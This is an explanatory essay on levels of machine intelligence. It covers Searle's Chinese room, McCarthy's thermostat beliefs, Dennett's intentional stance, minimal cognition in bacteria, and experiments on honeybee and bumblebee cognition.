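# Levels of machine intelligence: whether machines think, how broadly, and whether they can match or surpass humans

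## Two questions about machine intelligence, and what a level of thinking is

Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether a machine can think and how its thinking would compare with a person's. The dispute is partly about machines and partly about the word "intelligence", which has no agreed scientific definition. *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry by the philosopher Larry Hauser in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a workable account of intelligence as the capacity "to think extensively and well". Thinking well is mostly a matter of apt concepts, true representations and correct reasoning, and quickness usually counts as a further merit. Thinking extensively involves both breadth of content, the variety of things a system can think about, and breadth of process, the variety of mental operations it can use, such as inferring, planning, remembering or learning.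 Roughly, the more extensively a system thinks, the higher its level of thinking.

Hauser needs the word "roughly" because he gives no rule for adding the two kinds of breadth together. One program can be broader than another in content but narrower in process. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built in the early years of AI, split a goal into subgoals and searched for a path through them. It applied much the same process to new content when it moved from logic to puzzles, such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person canoe. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 dealt only with checkers, but it learned from experience as well as choosing moves. Hauser's definition does not settle which program ranks higher.

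Because thinking comes in levels, Hauser separates two questions. Can machines think at all? And can machine intelligence approach or surpass the human level?

### Why the two questions are independent

Answering one question does not settle the other if "human level" refers to performance, meaning what a machine gets done. If it meant genuine thought at the human level, a machine could not reach it without thinking, and the two questions would no longer be independent. Every combination of answers has a defender.

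Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, argued that his pocket calculator, which he named Cal, thinks at a very low level, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. He meant this in the ordinary sense in which anything thinks if it has at least one kind of mental state with content, and he did not claim that Cal was conscious or had a self. By contrast, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, granted that his desk adding machine could calculate but held that it understood nothing, any more than his car did. He thought people say that such a machine "knows how" to add because they extend their own purposes to their tools.

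Searle also gave the standard example of human-level performance without thought, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. He does not know that the symbols he receives are stories and questions about them, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

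Some researchers also defend the claim that machines now think at the human level. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes for large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It sorts the evidence into tiers, as Johnson reported for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next, an expert tier, requires gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen, Belkin and colleagues hold that leading models already meet every tier but the top one. They use the phrase "generally intelligent" rather than "thinking", as quoted in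 *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Concluding from this that the models think relies on a definition like Hauser's, in which intelligence is a capacity to think.

| | Below the human level across most mental tasks | At human-level performance on the tasks named |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks** | A pocket calculator, which does arithmetic and nothing else (Hauser) | Large language models, on conversation and expert problems (Chen and colleagues) |
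| **Does not think** | A desk adding machine (Searle) | The Chinese room, on written questions about stories (Searle) |

The left-hand column contains the same sort of device twice. Hauser and Searle agree about everything the device does but disagree about whether doing it is thinking, so examining its arithmetic more closely would not resolve their disagreement. Searle's argument applies to any program, so it would move the language models down a row whatever they scored. Others also dispute which column the models belong in. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to Chen and colleagues that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, and that they mistake ever better approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself.

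### Breadth, depth and speed

Speed and skill do not by themselves raise a level of thinking. Cal, the pocket calculator, is faster and more accurate at arithmetic than any human, but it does not think at a higher level than a mathematician. It deals only with numbers, and it can only add, subtract, multiply, divide, work out percentages and extract square roots. It has great depth, meaning that it performs well within a domain, and almost no breadth. MYCIN, an early medical program, had more content than Cal but was also narrow. It applied rules that its makers had drawn from interviews with expert diagnosticians, and it came close to expert skill at diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood but had no skill at anything else.

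At a colloquium in 1991, the computer scientist William Rapaport and Hauser disagreed about how many mental abilities a thing needs before we can say it thinks. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) collects the essay, the comments and the reply. Rapaport treats thinking as a spectrum. At the minimal end, a single mental ability is enough, so he accepts that the calculator, Cal, thinks in that sense, but he finds the conclusion unexciting. At the maximal end, a thing needs all or most mental abilities, roughly what it would take to pass Turing's conversational test, and calculating alone falls well short of that.

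Rapaport holds that the more mental abilities a system has, the more it thinks, but he doubts that word processing is a mental ability. He also wants the abilities to be connected. On his view, a laptop that runs a calculator program beside an unrelated text editor does not have a unified mind, though an endless office program whose parts all shared their data freely could perhaps think. Counting the domains a system covers can therefore overstate its breadth if the system is a bundle of separate tools.

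Hauser replied that Rapaport had confused how much a thing thinks with what "thinks" means. Lake Michigan holds more water than a glass does, but both hold water in the same sense. Hauser likewise supposed that he had more mental properties than his cat, but that "thinks" applied to both of them in the same sense. He seems to be right about the meaning of the word. If calculators and people lie along one spectrum, as Rapaport says, their different positions do not require a second sense of "thinks". Hauser's comparison does not answer Rapaport's point about connection as easily. More water in a lake is just more water, whereas connecting abilities may make possible some thinking that the same abilities could not produce separately.

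### Strong AI, weak AI and the argument from computation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines weak AI as the view that machines act intelligently or will do so, and strong AI as the further view that these actions can be real intelligence. Searle's definitions are slightly different. For him, weak AI treats the computer as a tool for testing hypotheses about the mind, and strong AI holds that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains human cognition. Under both definitions, strong AI concerns whether machines think and implies nothing about how broadly they do. Hauser's claim that Cal thinks, for example, is a strong AI claim, even though the level of thinking it attributes to Cal is close to the lowest possible.

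The main theoretical argument for strong AI is short:

1. Thought is some kind of computation.
2. Digital computers can carry out every possible computation.
3. Therefore digital computers can think.

The opening premise is computationalism. The premise about digital computers rests on work that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936–37. He described an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares. The machine scans one square at a time. The symbol there and the machine's current condition determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, shifts by one square, or changes its condition. Turing showed that one such machine, working from a coded description of any other, could do the other's work. Modern computers are physical versions of this universal machine. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached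 independently, extends the result to computation in general. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives the common formulation that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, meaning one that follows a step-by-step procedure requiring no insight.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what Turing machines can do, so it does not show that brains compute. Someone could accept it in full and still hold that thought is not computation of any kind. The mistake of inferring from the thesis that brains compute is called the Church-Turing fallacy, a name that The Brains Blog's *The Church-Turing Fallacy* takes from the philosopher Jack Copeland. The mistake is easy to make, and in The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* a philosopher reports being astonished to find it in an encyclopedia entry published under their own name. The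 entry moved from the claim that computers can perform any computation, until they run out of memory, to the claim that they can reproduce mental processes.

Computationalism therefore needs evidence of its own. Hauser thinks its best evidence is that it explains how a finite brain can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. A finite set of rules can apply again and again to its own results, and the meaning of each new sentence comes from the meanings of its parts. Descartes had taken this creativity with language as proof that a mind could not be a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the theory was orthodox for many years, but rival theories have since challenged it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* still counts it among the most influential and most contentious approaches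 to the mind. Philosophers also still debate whether a Turing machine can match every physical computation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out. If brains computed in a way that no Turing machine could reproduce, digital computers might be unable to think even if thought were computation.

If the argument is sound, a computer with the right program could think. It doesn't follow that any existing computer does, because some computation may not be thought even if all thought is computation. The argument also applies to human-level intelligence, since a universal machine could perform the computations that make up human thinking. But it leaves out speed and memory, so it doesn't indicate when anyone might build such a machine. It would need a further premise to show that machines could surpass humans.

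Two counterarguments start from other theories of what thought is. The dualist one, as Hauser states it, is that thought is conscious experience and machines cannot have conscious experiences, so machines cannot think. Hauser answers that nobody could find out whether a computer has experiences, and that by the same standard nobody could know that other people think. Since people are confident that others do think, they cannot be judging by consciousness. This reply undermines consciousness as a test of thinking, but it does not refute the view that thought consists in something private. However, the dualist also needs the premise that machines lack experience, which is just as hard to check.

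According to the brain-identity argument, thoughts are specific biological processes in brains, so artificial computers, which lack these processes, cannot think. Hauser objects that this would also cast doubt on whether intelligent extraterrestrials can think, and perhaps every species but our own. If the theory allows each species its own kind of thinking matter, computers could count as one more species.

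Searle's position escapes that objection. He holds that brains produce understanding through their physical powers, and that a different chemistry might have equivalent powers. He accepts that a machine could think, because human beings are machines of that sort. But he argues that running a program is not enough, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. Critics reply that the man in the Chinese room is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Hauser objects that treating the man's own sense of not understanding as decisive assumes dualism from the start.

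These objections all concern whether machines think. None sets a limit on how well machines can perform, and Searle's example even requires perfect answers. To argue that machines cannot reach the human level, one has to identify something they cannot do. The best-known argument of this kind begins with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that some mathematical truths cannot be proved within a given formal system. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that humans can know such truths and machines cannot. Turing had already replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limits. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine that could not know these truths might still think, and might match people at nearly everything else.

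### The lower threshold and the human-level threshold

Asking whether machines think at all raises the question of whether a system must meet some minimum to count as thinking. Hauser's encyclopedia entry mentions this possibility and leaves it open, though people readily describe even thermostats in mental terms. Rapaport looked for the minimum by considering simpler and simpler calculators. Cal Jr. can only add, and MiniCal can only add 2 and 3. MicroCal is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and NanoCal is a slip of paper with the whole sum written on it. To be consistent with Hauser, Rapaport was willing to say that MiniCal thinks, but he felt that he had crossed a boundary somewhere after it. He tentatively placed that boundary between physical devices that execute programs and static texts. If the boundary is there, the minimum depends on whether any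 process is running, regardless of how broad the system's abilities are.

Some philosophers hold that nothing thinks, or even calculates, unless it has enough interconnected mental abilities. Hauser calls this the unity objection and tests it with Sparky, a laptop that imitates Cal's procedures exactly. He says it would be odd to hold that Sparky calculates and Cal does not because Sparky can also do other things. Anyone who sets a minimum breadth has to explain which abilities it includes, how many, and why those. Descartes set the highest possible minimum, a reason that works in every kind of situation, and so denied thought to cats as well as oysters. If the lower threshold is set there, nothing below the human level can think, and one cell of the table has to be empty.

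A human-level threshold means little until someone specifies which humans and which tasks. Samuel's checkers program came to outplay Samuel, and the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Both programs performed at human level or better, but each did so at only one game, and their opponents were very different. Falling short of a human-level threshold also doesn't show that a machine falls below the lower threshold for thinking at all. Turing offered his test as a way for a machine to qualify as intelligent, and a machine that fails it may still think, as animals presumably do.

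The first cases are the narrowest systems, a thermostat and a bacterium, which may not meet the lower threshold. Honeybees and insect-like robots come next and have more to think about. An imaginary lookup table and Turing's imitation game then test how much broad behaviour can prove. Two ways of measuring level follow, one on a single universal scale and the other against a profile of human abilities. The remaining cases concern the human-level threshold: OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

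## The thermostat and the bacterium: is there a lowest level of thinking?

A room thermostat is about the simplest machine that anyone has seriously credited with beliefs. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, defended doing so in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He admitted that he did this partly to provoke people who thought such talk merely sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and leaves it as it is in between.

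McCarthy attributed three possible beliefs to the thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. Any thinking it does is limited to those three beliefs and involves no reasoning. It has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs or even whether the heat is on. McCarthy did not think it had to understand the concept "too cold" either. The sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, and nothing inside the thermostat has to correspond to its separate words.

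### McCarthy's conditions for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to machines. An ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. One advantage of doing so is that the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, whatever mechanism they use to measure temperature.

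Attributing beliefs to thermostats can suggest where to look for a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both were sensible places to look, but neither thermostat was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the system could not shut off the hot water.

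McCarthy also set criteria for a good ascription of beliefs. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, they should change for a reason, such as a new observation, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. Among ascriptions that explain the behaviour equally well, the one with the fewest beliefs is best. Stones neither change nor behave, so they get no beliefs. McCarthy expected further thought to make these criteria more precise, but wanted them to stay rather vague.

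McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to someone who has the complete text of its program, because the program's current state may be hidden and a full simulation may be a billion times too slow. This was his answer to a possible objection, that such descriptions are useful only when the person giving them doesn't know enough about the machine. But the usefulness of the description doesn't by itself show that the machine has beliefs, and critics have concentrated on that inference.

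### Searle's objection and the water running downhill

Searle rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs in the same 1980 article that introduced the Chinese room. He argued that if a thermostat literally has beliefs, then so do most of the other machines in the house, and "the mind is everywhere". He thought a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that a thermostat's states cannot. He acknowledged that he was asserting, without argument, that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and he treated this as a fact that any theory of mind had to start from.

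McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that he had not put minds everywhere. He wrote that telephones, light switches and calculators do not have beliefs, because attributing beliefs is useful only for systems that cannot be described as well in other terms. Thermostats are sometimes such systems. For example, a parent can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system has to include even though nobody would need the system just to count sets with one member or none.

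McCarthy's list of machines without beliefs includes the calculator, which Hauser argued does think. The two claims are compatible because Hauser credited his calculator with calculating, while McCarthy was writing about belief. A machine may therefore meet the lower threshold for one mental quality but not for another.

In 1989 Searle extended his objection to things that are not machines, pointing out that one can describe water flowing downhill as trying to reach the bottom and cleverly finding the easiest route. He warned that if such descriptions count as literal, "everything is mental". Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that people already recognise degrees of metaphor. They comfortably say that a computer's operating system recognised the print command, but they know they are speaking figuratively when they say that it erased their files out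 of hatred. On this account, how figurative a description is depends on how closely the thing's behaviour resembles that of something that recognises, tries or hates.

Water does badly by that standard. If it runs into a hollow halfway down the hill, it stays there, although the bottom is still below it. If we assumed that the water was trying to reach the bottom, we would expect it to look for a way out. We can predict both the stream and the pool just from knowing that water flows to adjoining lower ground. Ascribing a belief and a goal to the water adds nothing to that prediction, so McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs rules them out.

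Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, made the problem harder with the example of a stone falling off a cliff. The stone falls a distance s = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, so one could say that it computes this function in order to reach the ground on time. Cognitive scientists answer that the function describes the fall but the stone does not compute it, because the stone contains no representations for a computation to work on. Searle accepted that this distinction mattered but said that he had found no satisfactory definition of "representation" to support it. Without one, the answer does not explain how a stone differs from a thinker.

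### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a rival account of what it is to have a belief. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. "Intentional" is a technical term here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use "intentionality", from a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or thing, to mean the way mental states are about something.

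Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that no further fact about its insides is needed. He used a lectern to show that not everything meets this test. We could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there, but this predicts nothing we did not know beforehand. McCarthy (1983), whose method is close to Dennett's, wrote in a draft article that we ascribe beliefs and goals according to a principle of rationality.

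Searle accepts that people take this stance towards machines but regards talk of machines' beliefs as a figure of speech. Dennett argues that the patterns in behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them, so a prediction that uses them gets something right about the world. This answers the charge that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation, but it doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks, as Searle does, that a belief must be a particular kind of internal cause.

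### What a bacterium adds

Bacteria give a useful comparison, because they are alive and nobody designed them. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they all turn one way they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles briefly, ending up pointing in a new, more or less random direction. The bacterium finds food by chemotaxis, which is movement guided by chemicals:

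1. **Sensing.** Receptor proteins at the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate. Binding makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active.
2. **Comparing.** Other enzymes slowly add or remove small chemical tags on the receptors until the first enzyme returns to its usual activity. Because the tags lag behind by some seconds, they are a record of the recent concentration. The enzyme's activity at any moment therefore depends on how the present concentration compares with the recent one.
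3. **Changing the rate of tumbling.** When active, the enzyme produces a signal that makes the filaments reverse. If the concentration is rising, there is less of the signal, the cell tumbles less often, and its run in that direction lasts longer.

The bacterium keeps going for longer when conditions are improving, and over many runs this takes it towards the food without any steering. In 1972 the biochemists Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that such cells compare concentrations over time. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, into a stronger, uniform solution of attractant. No direction was better than any other, yet the bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as they do when approaching food, before going back to their usual tumbling.

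The bacterium has somewhat more breadth of content than the thermostat. It has receptors for several kinds of chemical and combines their signals, so an attractant and a repellent can counteract each other. It also has more breadth of process, because it compares the present with the past. The thermostat keeps a trace of the past, since within the two-degree band the heat is on or off depending on which limit the room last reached, but it doesn't compare that trace with the current reading.

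An engineer could easily add such a comparison to a thermostat, so the comparison does not separate living things from machines. The more lasting difference is what the process is for. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable for somebody else, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve.

### Minimal cognition

Biologists and philosophers who study minimal cognition look for the simplest systems that know or perceive anything. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set the lower limit at life. They held that living is a form of cognition, because a living thing keeps itself alive by responding suitably to its surroundings. On this view, every bacterium and plant qualifies.

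Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken set the threshold for cognition a little higher. *E. coli* can also respond to a new sugar by making the enzymes to digest it, but they classed this as metabolic adjustment rather than cognition. They counted chemotaxis as cognition because the cell coordinates sensing with movement and so changes its own relation to its surroundings. They also tied this coordination to the upkeep of a living body, which would exclude the thermostat even though it has a sensor and controls a furnace.

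Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa set a stricter standard, arguing that cognition requires representations whose content does not come from somebody else's interpretation. Adams has denied that bacteria meet it. The disagreement is partly about words, because many who apply "cognition" to bacteria do not mean that bacteria think the way people do. There is also a substantive disagreement about whether something has to maintain itself before it can think. Self-maintenance explains why finding food matters to a bacterium, but it isn't obvious why thinking would require it. If a robot reasoned well but depended on technicians for power and repairs, that dependence would be a strange reason to deny that it reasoned.

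### A series from the thermostat to a human

There are three positions on the lower threshold. It may be sharp, so that some definite step separates things that think from things that do not. It may be vague, with clear cases on both sides and no exact boundary. Or there may be no threshold, and thinking may be a matter of degree all the way down. One way to test them is to imagine a series in which each member can do a little more than the one before:

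- a thermostat with one sensor
- a heating system that detects whether its commands have worked and adapts when they have not, which McCarthy wanted after his valve stuck
- a bacterium, which compares the present with the recent past
- an insect that learns where food is and returns there
- a dog, which learns many different things about people and places
- a human adult, who can also reason about what they do not know and how to find it out

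The steps are large, but smaller ones can be put between them, such as one more sensor or a slightly longer memory. A defender of a sharp threshold has to say which small addition makes an unthinking thing think. Any choice looks arbitrary, but that does not refute the position, since there could be a sharp line that nobody can locate. Searle would also dispute the order of the series. He holds that understanding depends on physical powers like those of a brain, so no number of extra sensors or programs would by itself make a thermostat think.

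The view that thinking is a matter of degree all the way down avoids an arbitrary cutoff among systems from the thermostat upward, but it has trouble with simpler things. If water and stones think a very little, then mind is everywhere, as Searle warned. If they do not think at all, there is still a threshold to find somewhere between the stone and the thermostat. Searle noted that he understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. Understanding can therefore come in degrees and still be absent in some cases, and he held that a computer's understanding is zero rather than small.

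The vague threshold fits the series best. It allows that a human clearly thinks, that a stone clearly does not, and that there may be no right answer about the thermostat or the bacterium. The difference between thinking and not thinking can still be real, just as day differs from night even though dusk has no exact beginning. Some people doubt this because they assume that one small addition can never turn a non-thinker into a thinker. Since the thermostat does not think, they reason, neither does the next member of the series, nor the one after that, and eventually neither do we. But the same premise implies that removing one small ability can never stop a thing from thinking, so if humans think, the thermostat does too. The premise leads to opposite conclusions depending on where one starts, so the premise is at fault.

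"Thinking" also covers many abilities, which need not all begin at the same point in the series. In another draft, McCarthy (1983) argued against asking whether a machine has a mind as a single question. If the definition included most human mental qualities, the machines of the time would fail, and we would learn nothing about them. He preferred to consider each quality separately and ask when it is useful to ascribe it to a machine. Each quality then has its own lower threshold, probably a vague one, which explains how one person can credit a calculator with arithmetic while another denies that it has beliefs.

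### Can a thermostat be wrong?

One proposal is to draw the line at the capacity to misrepresent, that is, to take something to be so when it isn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of holding dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor. The thermostat takes the room to be colder than it is and wrongly turns on the furnace. People already speak of such devices as capable of error. McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left in a cold draught will "think" that the whole room is cold and overheat the bed.

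The proposal excludes water and stones, because water that collects in a hollow has not made a mistake about where the bottom is, and a stone cannot fall incorrectly. But in the dry ice case, the air around the sensor really is cold, and one could say that the thermostat detects this correctly. It is wrong only if its state is about the room, and perhaps its state is about the room only because people installed the device to heat one. McCarthy saw that the choice of description matters. He said that to allow for errors in the thermometer, we would have to ascribe beliefs about what the temperature is, and not just the belief that the room is too cold or too hot.

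A bacterium's errors do not depend on an owner's purposes. *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot digest, and a natural explanation is that it inherited a response that usually leads to food. But one can also say that it correctly detected the chemical and represented nothing about food. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this difficulty with bacteria that contain tiny magnets and live where oxygen would kill them. In the northern hemisphere, their magnets direct them down, away from the oxygen near the surface. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, their magnets direct them up, towards the oxygen. They may have misrepresented where the safe water is, or correctly followed a magnetic field in a place where that is fatal.

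Dretske's solution was to require more than one route to the same fact. Suppose a thermostat has a second sensor across the room. When someone puts dry ice beside the first sensor, the thermostat compares the two readings and discounts the odd one. It then uses both readings as evidence about the room, and "the room" is no longer just the owner's label for whatever is near a sensor. Dennett made a similar point about a thermostat that gradually gains more ways of sensing and acting. Its states fit fewer and fewer situations until it makes sense to say that they represent one in particular, but this doesn't begin at any single moment. Misrepresentation therefore gives a vague threshold too, and the simple thermostat is near its lower end. Misrepresentation is also more plausible as a requirement for thinking than as proof of it, since a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is wrong about the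 fire, but few people would conclude that it thinks.

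## The honeybee and the insect-like robot: what breadth of content means

An insect deals with far more than a thermostat does, including food, nests, landmarks and enemies. A story about a digger wasp has persuaded many people that insects do this without thinking. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young and drags it to the edge of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the edge and goes inside again. In the usual version, a *Sphex* wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

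Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre repeated the test forty times on one wasp, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham also saw a wasp break the routine, after four to seven repetitions. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

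Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test, published in 1985, on 31 wasps. She moved each wasp's prey to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, ten stopped repeating the visit, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is therefore real and fairly common, but many wasps do not continue it indefinitely. It may also have a use. Walter Teschner observed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow before grasping the prey, so a wasp that skipped it would need another way to turn.

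Another study that Keijzer describes gives more evidence of what a wasp can represent. A smaller digger wasp looks after several nests at once, each with a larva at a different stage. She first visits a nest without bringing food, and later brings caterpillars to suit what she found there. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the number of caterpillars in plaster nests and showed that the first visit was an inspection, whose effect could last into the next day. So an animal that gets stuck in one part of its routine may still keep track of a good deal.

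### What bees can learn

Honeybees can learn to choose whatever matches something they have just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes how Giurfa and his colleagues showed this in 2001. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. The matching arm held sugar solution, and its position changed at random. After 60 trials with colours, the researchers switched to striped patterns, and the bees still chose the one that matched the sample. Bees trained on stripes did the same with colours, and the rule also carried over from smells to colours. Other bees learned to choose whatever did not match. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) gives their accuracy as about 75%, compared with 50%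 for guessing.

A bee that had only learned that blue meant sugar would not know which item to choose when the colours disappeared. Critics suggested that the bees were showing flower constancy, their habit of staying with one kind of flower as long as it provides food. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food, and the sample in the maze never provided any. Flower constancy also would not explain how bees learn to choose the item that differs from the sample.

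Cope and colleagues found a simpler mechanism that could produce both results. Certain cells in a bee's brain respond less strongly to something the bee has just encountered. Their computer model adds inhibitory cells that fire only when this response is strong, so they fire only for new things and can discourage the simulated bee from approaching them. If choosing new things brings no sugar, the discouragement grows and the simulated bee learns to choose matches. If it does bring sugar, the discouragement weakens and the simulated bee learns to choose whatever is different. The mechanism works for colours, stripes or smells because it depends only on whether a thing is new. A bee that worked this way would respond to sameness in general, but it might be unable to use the idea for anything else.

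In Giurfa's review, bees also learned to match displays by the number of items, two or three, when the colours, shapes and arrangement had changed, so familiarity with the sample's appearance doesn't explain all the results. They became unreliable at about four items.

Howard et al. (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, went further and tested whether bees could place zero below one. They trained bees on displays of one to six shapes, rewarding some for choosing the display with fewer shapes and others for choosing the one with more. Each bee had to reach at least 80% accuracy before it saw a blank display, as Howard, Dyer and Avarguès-Weber explain in *The honey bee understands the concept of zero*. Bees trained to choose fewer shapes then preferred the blank. They chose it over a single shape 63% of the time, according to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*,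 and more often when the other display had more shapes.

The biologist Clint Perry suggested to Smithsonian Magazine that bees may simply have learned how often each kind of display brought a reward. This could explain the choices of bees that had trained with blanks, but it doesn't as easily explain the choices of bees that had never seen one.

Visual cues are a more serious difficulty. A display with more shapes usually has more edges and more alternation between light and dark, and a blank has neither. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained 20 honeybees on the same kind of display, then tested them on displays where these cues conflicted with number. For example, bees trained to choose more shapes had to choose between three shapes and two shapes with more edge. About 63% of choices followed the visual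 cues. A model with only nine neurons, which responded to light and dark and had no representation of number, also ranked the blank lowest.

Mirko Zanon, Howard and others have since re-analysed the displays according to what a bee's eyes can resolve. Deccan Herald's *Honeybee cognition* quotes Zanon as saying that what remains is "actual sensitivity to number". This weakens the explanation based on light and dark. But the displays in the earlier test also differed in edge length and in how widely the shapes were spread, and the bees had followed those cues when they conflicted with number. Bees may be able to use number and still prefer an easier cue.

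*Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* describes a network that estimates how many items there are by inspecting them one at a time. If bees do the same, they are sensitive to number, even if the mechanism is simple and needs few neurons.

Two experiments on bumblebees concern actions. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017), bees had to move a ball to a target for a reward. Some first watched a live or model bee do it, some saw a hidden magnet move the ball, and some had no demonstration. Those that watched a bee learned best. The demonstrators moved a ball a long way, but the observers used the ball nearest the target, even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved. In Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in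 goal*, the bee researcher Dave Goulson points out that bumblebees naturally drag nesting material backwards. The movement was probably familiar, though its use was new. *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own* (Garcia de Jesús, 2026) reports that bumblebees with no training used a ball as a ladder to reach sugar.

The other experiment tested whether bees could learn from each other something that none could work out alone. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) had reported that some bees opened a puzzle box without a demonstrator. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges and others therefore built a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. No bee opened it unaided, and the demonstrators needed a temporary reward for the first step during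 their training. But a third of the bees that watched them learned to open the box without ever receiving that reward.

### The Generality Constraint and systematicity

These experiments show that a bee can respond to more things, but not how far it can recombine them. The philosopher Gareth Evans made recombination a requirement for thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his Generality Constraint, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any other property *G* they have an idea of. They must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, for any other object *b* they have an idea of.

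Suppose someone can think that Anna is tired and that Ben is hungry. Evans would expect them to be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tired. He argued that thinking that Anna is tired uses two abilities, thinking about Anna and thinking about tiredness, and that each should be available for other thoughts. If a creature could only think "Anna-is-tired" as a whole, we would have little reason to say that it was thinking about Anna. Evans restricted his constraint to properties that make sense for the object.

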